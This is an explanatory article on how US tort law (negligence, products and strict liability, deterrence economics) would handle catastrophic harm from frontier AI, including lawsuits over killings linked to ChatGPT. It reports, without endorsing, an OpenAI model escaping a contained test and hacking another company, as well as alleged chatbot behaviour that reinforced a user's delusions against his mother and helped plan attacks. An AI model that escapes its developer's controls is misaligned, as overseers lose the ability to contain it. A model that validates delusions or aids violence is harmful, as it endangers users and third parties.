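# Liability for Catastrophic Harm from Frontier AI

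## What can courts already make an AI developer pay for?

Liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI concerns who pays when one of the most capable general-purpose AI models causes a disaster or helps someone cause one. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train these frontier models and control their release. Scholars and legislators have proposed making these developers pay more than they would under ordinary law, limiting what they pay, or requiring them to carry insurance. All of these proposals start from rules that courts already apply, most of which, in the United States, are part of tort law.

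A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can order compensation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for members of Congress, tort law serves to compensate victims, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. It is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. A victim of an AI disaster could therefore sue today, even without an AI statute, but the rules would usually depend on which state's law applied.

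### Negligence, taken through one case

Suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model. Its tests showed that the model can find and exploit flaws in common software. It released the model with a filter to block such requests, but users learned to bypass it within days. A criminal with modest skills also bypasses the filter and, with the model's help, breaks into a hospital group's network and shuts it down for nine days. The hospitals turn ambulances away, staff cannot see drug charts, and eleven patients die. The police never find the criminal, and the patients' families sue the developer.

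A company is liable in negligence when it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. The families have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The patients can probably show that the developer owed them a duty of care, though perhaps not in every state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people's bodies or property. This duty extends to anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk, even if, like the patients, they never bought anything from the developer. But judges make exceptions. Some have shielded gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse, and others have ruled that a car dealer need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. The developer would ask for similar protection from liability for a criminal stranger's acts, and van der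 Merwe and colleagues think states could differ on whether to grant it.

Breach means the developer fell short of reasonable care. A California judge tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The families would bring evidence of what the tests showed, what rival companies did with equally capable models, and how long the developer left a broken filter in place. Courts generally treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and often treat the violation of a protective statute as strong or even conclusive evidence. The developer would point to its testing as proof of care, but the test reports would also show that it knew of the danger. Ketan Ramakrishnan worries in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this gives developers a reason not to look for dangers.

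The families could lose on causation. They must show that the patients would have lived but for the developer's breach, and that the breach led to the deaths directly enough for a court to accept, which usually means that the developer could have anticipated this kind of harm. Even if they prove that the criminal used the model, they must also show that a better filter would have stopped him. He might have found a way around that filter too, or used a rival's model instead.

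Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, argues that this step will make it hard to hold developers liable, because the models are too opaque for anyone to trace what extra testing would have changed. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often require less proof of causation once a plaintiff has shown clear carelessness. One of his examples is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a drug overdose case in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Under that reasoning, the families' case would reach a jury. The reply is fair, but whether a court requires less proof depends on the judge, and in *Zuchowicz* no criminal act came between the carelessness and the injury.

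The damage element is easy to prove here because people died. A court can award compensation for measurable losses, such as medical bills, and for pain and suffering. If the developer behaved egregiously, the court can add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are meant to punish or deter. Constitutional and statutory limits apply to some of these awards.

### Losses of money alone

Because of the same attack, a clinic that depended on the hospital's laboratory could not bill for nine days, and suppliers lost orders. The economic-loss rule would probably bar their negligence claims, since courts usually refuse to compensate a financial loss when the claimant suffered no injury or property damage. The hospital group itself would have to argue that wiped records or ruined machines count as damaged property, because it would struggle to recover for lost revenue alone.

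Judges justify the rule on the practical ground that financial harm spreads from one business to the next and foreseeability sets no firm limit on liability. The exceptions vary by state. Switching to strict liability would not necessarily avoid the rule, because some courts apply it to strict liability claims too.

An attack that froze a country's payment systems for a week could cost billions without injuring anyone or damaging property, and negligence law might not cover most of that loss. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap when a developer carelessly deploys an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, who has no claim against the developer under existing negligence doctrine. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cases where a model behaves as a human fraudster or criminal would.

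### Sharing the bill

The criminal was at fault as well as the developer, and the hospital group may have been too, if it had left known flaws unrepaired. Suppose the eleven families' losses come to $100 million and a jury assigns 80% of the responsibility to the criminal, 15% to the hospital group and 5% to the developer.

In a state with joint and several liability, the families can collect the whole $100 million from the developer. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable when two or more defendants*, a law firm's note for clients, warns that many defendants assume they can owe no more than their own percentage and learn otherwise late. Under the alternative, which *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* calls several-only liability, the developer would owe $5 million, and with the criminal missing, the families would never recover the rest. When the attacker can't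 be traced and the developer is rich, the choice between these rules can matter more than the percentages the jury assigns. Only some states follow the joint rule, as IRMI's insurance glossary entry *joint and several liability* points out, and no state lets a plaintiff collect twice for the same loss.

### Products liability and strict liability

The families could also try suing under products liability, which applies to those who make or sell a defective product and would not require proof of carelessness. They would have to prove that the developer was in the business of selling such products and sold this one, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the deaths. The families need not have been customers, since the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) explains that the law covers injury to third parties as well as buyers.

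Deciding whether a product is defective involves some of the same questions as negligence. Under one California test, once the families show that the model's design was a substantial factor in the harm, the developer loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors weigh how grave and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. That is close to asking whether the developer was careful, but the developer now carries the burden of proof on the central question. The test applies only if the court accepts that an AI model is a product, which state courts have not clearly settled.

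Plain strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm it caused, even if it was careful. Courts impose it on a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. If frontier AI were on that list, the families would have to prove that the developer's activity caused the deaths, but the quality of the filter would not matter. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are slow to add to the list and typically decline to apply this liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That limit does not clearly apply to the hospital case, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers has arguably never given up control of it.

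### What applies today

Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. He also advocates negligence as the right rule for AI, but others share his reading of the present law. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said that under current law, judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model, which is harder while norms of reasonable AI safety are still forming.

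Plaintiffs' lawyers are more hopeful about the other routes. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and products liability law can do much of what is needed to hold such companies liable. One notable ruling supports him. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product when it refused to dismiss a suit over a teenager's suicide. But that ruling does not bind other courts, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The first suits over frontier models mostly concern suicide, delusion and other harm to individuals, so they give little indication of how a judge would handle a case involving hundreds of deaths.

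Negligence has one advantage that the hospital case, as told so far, does not bring out. Products liability depends on a sale or other commercial distribution, and some of the most worrying routes to disaster involve neither. Change the facts so that the developer never released the model:

- The model attacks the hospital during an internal test or while doing research work inside the company. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues offered a computer worm that escapes a developer's test environment as a hypothetical. In July 2026 an OpenAI model did escape from a contained test and hacked another company, Hugging Face.
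- A thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from a badly secured server and uses them for the attack. Ramakrishnan points to a 2008 Florida decision that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.
- The developer hands a copy to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and an insider there misuses it.

In each case the families could sue in negligence, and products liability would almost certainly fail. A court might treat open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as a distribution if the developer did it for commercial advantage. Otherwise, products liability probably doesn't apply and negligence remains. Open release also leaves less evidence, because the developer has no log of what an attacker did with a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan thinks this creates a bad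 incentive under any liability rule, but that negligence partly offsets it, since a developer that picks the riskier form of release without good reason is more likely to be found in breach.

### What counts as catastrophic

Tort law has no separate category for catastrophes, so judges apply the same elements to one death and to ten thousand. Legislatures have started to define catastrophe for other purposes. One enacted example, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack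 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

If the hospital attack had killed sixty people instead of eleven, it would have passed the numerical threshold but probably still fallen outside the definition under the second condition, because a human criminal directed it. If he had typed one instruction and left the model to do the rest, the attack might have met the definition. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's Attorney General enforces these duties through civil penalties. Whether or not the attack met the definition, the families' claim for compensation would still rest on ordinary tort law.

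That law works less well as the harm grows. Damages from a very large disaster can exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of paying them deters it less (the judgment-proof problem). Disasters are rare, so courts get few cases in which to establish what care requires before a catastrophe. Many parties contribute to the harm, including the developer, the cloud host, the firm that adapted the model and the person who misused it. Victims may be unable to prove which model was involved, or even that one was.

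The main proposals for changing the rules are these:

- Strict liability for harm from frontier AI development.
- Punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a much larger risk.
- A legal cap on liability, with compulsory insurance and all claims directed at one party, as in nuclear power.
- Safe harbours, which protect a developer from some or all liability if it meets stated safety conditions.
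- Public nuisance suits, in which governments sue over harm to the public's health or safety.
- A statutory duty of care for the largest models, as in California's vetoed bill SB 1047.
- Easier proof of fault and causation, as in the directive that the European Union withdrew.
- International agreements on who pays when the harm crosses a border.

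## Can damages deter a risk too large for anyone to pay for?

Economists judge liability mainly by how it affects what a company spends on safety before an accident. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, without a regulator having to specify which ones. This works fairly well when the company can afford the damages. When the harm exceeds everything the company owns, the incentive can shrink to a small fraction of what it should be.

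### The deterrence condition

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives a simple model. Write x for the cost of a firm's care, p(x) for the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm takes more care, and L for the harm an accident does. Society bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability:

x + p(x)L

This sum is smallest when −p′(x)L = 1. In words, the firm should keep adding care until one more dollar of it prevents only one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm that can pay L in full faces the same sum as society, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also the best for everyone. For a single precaution that costs c and lowers the chance of an accident from p₀ to p₁, the firm goes ahead if

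c < (p₀ − p₁)L

If the firm's assets, A, are smaller than L, no court can collect more than A. A firm that cares only about its expected costs therefore counts its potential liability as A instead of L. This is called the judgment-proof problem. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility itself can lose only $100 million.

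The same calculation works for a frontier developer. Suppose it is worth $500 billion, and its work carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000. This would reduce expected harm by $5 billion a year (0.0005 × $10 trillion), so society should want the precaution. But the developer can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $250 million a year (0.0005 × $500 billion), and it would refuse. The precaution would break even only for a company worth $4 trillion.

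The shortfall also affects whether the developer runs the project at all. With a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer counts only $0.5 billion of it. If the project is worth $3 billion a year and no precaution is available, the developer goes ahead, at a net loss to society. A law could require developers to hold enough assets to cover the worst case, but a $10 trillion requirement would shut them all down, including any willing to pay the expected $10 billion a year.

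### Negligence near insolvency

Under negligence, a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing, which strengthens its incentive to take care. If the developer knows that a court would require the precaution, taking it eliminates the developer's whole expected liability of $0.5 billion a year, whereas under strict liability it would save only half of that. The larger saving still doesn't justify spending $2 billion. But if the precaution cost $400 million, the developer would take it under negligence and refuse it under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that negligence can induce proper care from some firms with too few assets for strict liability to induce it, but that negligence also fails below a certain level of assets.

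Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for AI. In one of his illustrations, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage, and the chance of disaster is 2%. A basic safety programme would cut that chance to 1% for $10 million, an advanced one to 0.5% for $50 million, and a comprehensive one to 0.1% for $200 million. Society gains most from the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one.

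Ramakrishnan holds that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes, but in his example this is true only of the advanced one. If the court requires the advanced programme, the developer can pay $50 million for it and owe nothing. The basic programme would have an expected cost of $60 million, made up of $10 million for the programme and $50 million in expected liability. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer does better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence and attributes this to litigation costs, legal uncertainty and mistaken verdicts, but in his example it remains even with a perfect court.

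He also argues, on more practical grounds, that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following the best safety practice may save the firm from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyers can't make that argument, so engineers and business staff may listen to them less.

Economists disagree about how to rank the two rules. Shavell treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's wealth. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, which revisits his analysis, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence does when care costs money. Most AI safety work costs money, in staff, computing time and delayed releases. The $400 million example still holds, but only because the developer in it knows exactly what the court will require, and no AI developer knows that yet.

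### Further obstacles

The arithmetic so far assumes that a disaster would at least cost the developer everything it has. Even that is optimistic.

Human extinction would leave no court to award damages and no plaintiff to collect them. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil groups extinction with disasters that would stop the legal system from working and those, such as one that killed a million people, that would bankrupt any company and exceed any plausible insurance policy. He grants that developers would die in an extinction too, but a person's fear of death is a small incentive compared with the eight billion lives at stake.

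In lesser disasters, limited liability protects shareholders. If the company fails, they lose their shares but keep everything else they own. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners, including a parent company, pay. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the owners have assets at stake and can control what the company does. A large investor with no say over a model's release would meet only the first condition.

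Lawsuits are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years, or even decades, can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a $500 billion loss ten years away counts as about $193 billion today, and the precaution's value to the developer falls from $0.25 billion to about $0.1 billion. Investors would probably sell their shares long before the judgment, which would weaken this effect. Ramakrishnan sees a worse danger during the wait. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may "gamble for resurrection" on a risky project that could earn enough to keep it in business. For an AI company, that could mean racing even faster towards superhuman systems.

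Managers may doubt the risk. If they put the yearly chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, halving that chance is worth only $2.5 million to them. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about a kind of winner's curse, in which the companies most convinced that their models are safe are the most eager to deploy them, whether or not they are right.

A developer that believes the risk is real may still lose business to rivals that don't, or that courts can't reach. Weil concedes that liability has limits here. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese companies learn from them and catch up, and OpenAI responds by moving faster and releases a system that causes harm. Meta contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

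### Evidence from toxic spills

Nobody can measure the effect of liability on AI catastrophes that haven't happened, so the evidence has to come from other industries. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) uses differences between American states' laws on cleaning up toxic waste. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable, and by 1995, 40 did, while the others relied on negligence. The paper covers all fifty states and the District of Columbia over those nine years and counts the people injured in chemical spills at industrial plants, on average about 13 per state per year.

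Simply comparing states with and without strict liability would mislead, because states with more serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Alberini and Austin therefore predicted each state's choice of rule from factors such as its past spills, waste sites and politics, and then related injuries to the predicted choice instead of the actual one. Strict liability appeared to make spills less serious only after this correction. The finding is plausible, but it depends heavily on the correction. Past spills, for example, might affect later injuries in ways unrelated to the law.

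In the journal version of the paper, Alberini and Austin (2002) report that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases. But in states with strict liability, small firms were associated with more releases, possibly because they had specialised in riskier processes.

Another study by Alberini and Austin, *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, analyzed the number of spills separately for each family of chemicals. For halogenated solvents, a state's liability rule did not help explain the number of spills after accounting for the number of plants and the mix of industries. For acids, ammonia and chlorine, small firms seemed to cause a disproportionate number of spills under strict liability. The study did not model why states chose their rules, which weakens its null result as evidence against deterrence.

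The results for small firms matter because a large company can limit its liability by giving risky work to a small one. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Alberini and Austin recount that both companies illegally discharged Kepone into the James River in Virginia. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected, because the company was by then worth $32. Alberini and Austin also cite Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), who found evidence that wealthier firms may have spun off or subcontracted risky work after they became strictly liable for workers' exposure to carcinogens.

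A frontier developer can't easily hand its largest training runs to a company worth $32, but it could still release a dangerous model through a thinly funded subsidiary or leave the riskiest uses to small firms that adapt its model.

These studies give some reason to think that liability reduces frequent accidents that a large firm can pay for, but they offer little guidance on a disaster that may happen once and cost trillions. Lawsuits may also deter companies by threatening their reputation. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear this more than losing the money, which could make liability more effective than a comparison of damages and assets implies. But a company that goes bankrupt loses its reputation anyway, so the fear of losing it probably helps most with smaller harms.

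### Centrepiece or gap-filler

In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law should play a subsidiary role, filling the gap until legislators regulate frontier AI and supporting regulators afterwards. Weil disagreed three months later in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that developers impose risks on outsiders without having to pay for the harm. A tax can fix this problem for carbon emissions, because economists can estimate the harm that a ton of carbon dioxide does. Nobody can make such an estimate for a particular decision in an AI lab. But when an AI system does cause harm, victims can probably trace it to a company more easily than they could trace a flood to a power station.

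Weil's best argument is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so a regulator can't prescribe the steps. Liability leaves it to the companies, which have most of the expertise, to find those steps. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a lab that thinks releasing its model now carries a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. He wants the lab to have a reason to wait six months for better tools, even if no rule requires the delay.

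Van der Merwe and colleagues answer that damages have limits. A firm can't pay more than it has, some victims will never learn that AI was involved, and judges sometimes limit liability because they find its size unfair. Regulation avoids the first limit. A regulator can order the $2 billion precaution however little the developer owns, provided the regulator knows the precaution exists and is worth the money. Weil replies that regulators must estimate the same risks as a jury, but earlier and with less information, since the jury has seen how the system failed. In 1986, Shavell identified another weakness of regulation. A firm that follows every rule pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it still has too much reason to take on dangerous work.

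The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weil accepts that compensation alone can't deter the largest disasters, and van der Merwe and colleagues want to keep tort suits even under strong regulation. To strengthen deterrence, Weil would add punitive damages after small accidents that could have been far worse. He would have legislators set the rules in advance, because companies respond to the liability they expect. He would also require insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious party, also has to judge the risk.

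His position therefore depends on those additions working, and he admits that the punitive damages might not, because there may be no small accidents before the large one, or because the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little about large ones. He doubts either is likely but gives little evidence for this. If he is wrong, liability could still be the centrepiece for ordinary harm, but not for catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues, for their part, rely on a competent regulator, but they could not say whether or when the United States would have one.

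Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules for AI might be premature and that tort law was the better tool. By 2026 he thought regulation was urgent, because highly dangerous capabilities had started to emerge.

### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

As in the hospital case, a developer's own test reports can count against it in court, which gives it a reason not to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan adds that such reports can help plaintiffs prove causation, and that proof of what the company knew can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason not to test, but regulators often force them to test and disclose. American AI developers face no comparable requirement, although society depends on them to discover what their models can do.

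The first lawsuits offer some support for both sides. Ramakrishnan describes the suit that the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, brought against OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and overruled safety staff who asked for more time. A cautious lawyer might conclude that staff should put fewer objections in writing. But OpenAI said in its defence that its testing of the model, GPT-4o, had been thorough and had covered users' mental health, which it couldn't have argued if it had done no testing.

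The best general answer to Ramakrishnan is that a developer that doesn't look for dangers will also pay for accidents it could have prevented. This answer works for harms the developer can afford. But for the $10 trillion disaster, even knowing how to remove the risk completely is worth at most $0.5 billion a year to the developer, so it has much less reason to find out.

Strict liability might help, because plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness and so would not need documents that show it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues listed it as one possible fix in 2024. They also suggested that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, and let companies use those records as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan now thinks that strict liability would solve part of the problem at most. Juries would still award more against a company that knew of the danger,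 and evidence that a model caused harm would cost a developer even more if it had to pay regardless of fault.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could instead penalise ignorance. A developer that wrongfully injured someone would owe extra damages if it had failed to discover or disclose the incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had hired no such experts would have to pay damages personally. Their wealth would cover almost none of a $10 trillion loss, but they would face a threat from which limited liability otherwise protects them. He still doubts that these penalties would fully offset the incentive not to look for risks. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to empower government officials or independent experts to check that they do so properly.

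## Is a developer liable when someone uses its model to kill many people?

In the hospital case, a criminal chose the target and directed the attack, and the developer's lawyers would rely heavily on that fact. A developer could make the same argument after a mass shooting or a biological attack that someone prepared with a model's help. American courts sometimes hold a careless company liable for a stranger's crime, but they have usually refused when the company had only made a useful product that a killer turned into a weapon. No court appears to have decided yet how this applies to AI developers, although several groups of bereaved families have asked judges to do so.

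### The first suits over killings

In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counts more than 50 suits against OpenAI over harm to consumers as of September 2026. Some of these suits concern people killed by a user.

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate's suit, *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). California courts later grouped it with about a dozen other cases against OpenAI (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, where a judge refused in April 2026 to halt the case in favour of the state case but did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

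A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleging that the suspect had planned the attack over months of conversations with ChatGPT. Other families and survivors later sued too. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

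The largest group of suits comes from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police, and she opened a second account. Families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed 41 suits in a federal court in California. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in November to dismiss all of them. The judge had not yet heard the company's earlier request to move the litigation to Canada.

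### Is there a duty to guard against crime?

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but need not. Under Section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's misconduct, including crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the master keys in an open lobby can be negligent even though a burglar has to take them before anyone is harmed.

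A company that merely fails to prevent a crime is less likely to be liable, because it usually has no duty to protect or warn others unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court found such a relationship between a psychotherapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a particular woman.

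The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of both creating the risk and failing to warn of it. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), one injured girl's lawyers allege that ChatGPT deepened the killer's fixation on violence. If the plaintiffs can prove that, the general duty of care applies and they don't need to show a special relationship. But the public knows little about what ChatGPT told the killer, and the most damaging fact so far, that OpenAI closed the killer's account, mainly supports the failure-to-warn claim. OpenAI answers that the duty to protect third parties doesn't apply because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

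OpenAI's published policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). A voluntary promise to protect people can create a duty, but normally only if breaking it increased the danger or someone relied on it. OpenAI's policy probably didn't change what the people of Tumbler Ridge did to protect themselves.

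### Foreseeability after two bombings

In 1993 terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and killed six people. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the buildings, sued the makers of the fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they should have made it harder to turn into an explosive. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled for the manufacturers because they had no duty to prevent the attack and the bombers' acts broke the chain of causation. To show that the attack was foreseeable, the Port Authority cited an accidental explosion about fifty years earlier, an American bombing almost thirty years earlier and scattered attacks abroad, but the court thought these showed only a remote possibility of such a bombing.

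Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, lost a similar suit. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), they alleged that ICI had carelessly let a more dangerous grade of its material reach the public as ordinary fertiliser. Another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because so few people could build such a bomb that ICI had no reason to expect one of them among its customers.

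That reasoning fits frontier AI badly. Suppose a man with no scientific training spends months asking a model for help with a biological attack, the model corrects his mistakes, and 2,000 people die. Such a model is dangerous because it increases the number of people who could carry out a difficult attack. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them could do so. After such a statement, OpenAI could hardly call this kind of misuse unforeseeable.

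Shootings are harder cases because a company may foresee violence by some users without knowing which ones. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs cite earlier attackers who allegedly consulted ChatGPT, including a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas and a teenager who stabbed people at a Finnish school. OpenAI points out that the killer sent more than 10,000 messages and none mentioned her school. In one of the Florida cases, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

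Courts don't always require that much knowledge. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss claims against airlines, airport security firms and others by people injured on the ground and the families of those killed there. The airlines argued that nobody could have expected hijackers to fly planes into buildings. Hellerstein held that it was enough that they could foresee a hijacked plane crashing and killing people on the ground. He also let claims proceed against Boeing over cockpit doors that the hijackers had got through. Congress had capped the airlines' liability at their insurance cover, but the cap did not determine whether they owed a duty. The wrongful-death suits ended without a jury deciding whether the airlines had been careless.

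A developer could distinguish the September 11 case by arguing that airlines screened passengers under federal rules meant to stop hijackers, while AI developers' misuse filters are mostly voluntary. Still, reviewing conversations for signs of an attack is much closer to airport screening than anything a fertiliser maker did.

A plaintiff must also show that the kind of harm that occurred was foreseeable. In the Soelberg estate's case, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg noted that what OpenAI knew about the risk of a user harming himself may differ from what it knew about the risk to his mother, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Evidence about suicides may therefore do little to help murder victims' families prove foreseeability.

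### Proving carelessness

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make an unusually specific allegation of breach. They say that OpenAI's own investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended alerting the Canadian police, but that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part, as NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports, and maintains that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. If the case reached trial, jurors who had seen the chat logs and knew what happened next would have to decide whether that judgement was reasonable at the time.

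For plaintiffs who have no such internal dispute to point to, Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone, without expert evidence about how the company trained or tested it. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the Adams case, a chatbot agrees with a psychotic user that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he kills her. No court has adopted the proposal for AI, and it would help plaintiffs less after a biological attack. If the attacker disguised his purpose and the model gave correct answers to innocent-looking questions, the answers alone might show no malfunction. The victims' families would then have to prove that the developer should have tested more, filtered better or delayed release.

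### Would the killer have managed without the model?

In response to the Chabba suit, an OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet" (CNA, *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court*, 2026). This is an argument about but-for causation, because the model's help made no difference if the killer would have done the same with a search engine.

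A little arithmetic shows how much the argument matters. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds when the developer has been careless, and q the chance that it would have succeeded had the developer taken proper care. The figure q includes every substitute the attacker could have used, such as books, websites or another company's model. If carelessness never makes an attack less likely to succeed, then after a successful attack the chance that carelessness made the difference is

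(p − q) / p

A plaintiff normally has to show that this figure is above 50%, so p must be more than twice q. Some American courts have used the same doubling test for toxic exposures. If proper care would have cut the attacker's chance of success from 5% to 2%, the figure is 60% and the families can win. If it would have cut the chance only to 4%, the figure is 20% and they lose, even though one in five successful attacks of this kind would have failed with proper care. A developer whose carelessness helped many attackers by this smaller amount could cause a great deal of harm without ever losing a case on causation.

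The substitutes argument is stronger for shootings than for biological attacks. A gunman needs little expertise, and much of what he wants to know is easy to find. A novice attempting a biological attack, which normally takes years of training, might depend on patient, tailored help that no website gives. Jay Edelson, who represents the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, similarly contrasts a user who searches Google for a gun shop with one whose chatbot helps plan murders. His comparison is persuasive only if the logs show that kind of help.

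If four companies have released equally capable models with equally weak filters, each can argue that the attacker would have used one of the other three. A court might reject that defence, since the law doesn't usually excuse someone for causing a death just because another person was ready to cause it. Otherwise all four developers could escape liability. The defence is harder to dismiss if a careful developer would have blocked the attacker but a rival's model would lawfully have helped him.

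Whether OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the police caused the harm depends on what the police would have done with a warning. CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge* reports that the killer had previously been held under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and that the plaintiffs allege the authorities had temporarily removed guns from her home. This suggests that the police would have taken a warning seriously, but also that they might have intervened and still not prevented the attack.

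### Does the crime break the chain?

Even if the killings would not have happened without the model, the developer can argue that the killer's decision was the real cause, which lawyers call a superseding cause. The fertiliser makers won partly on this ground.

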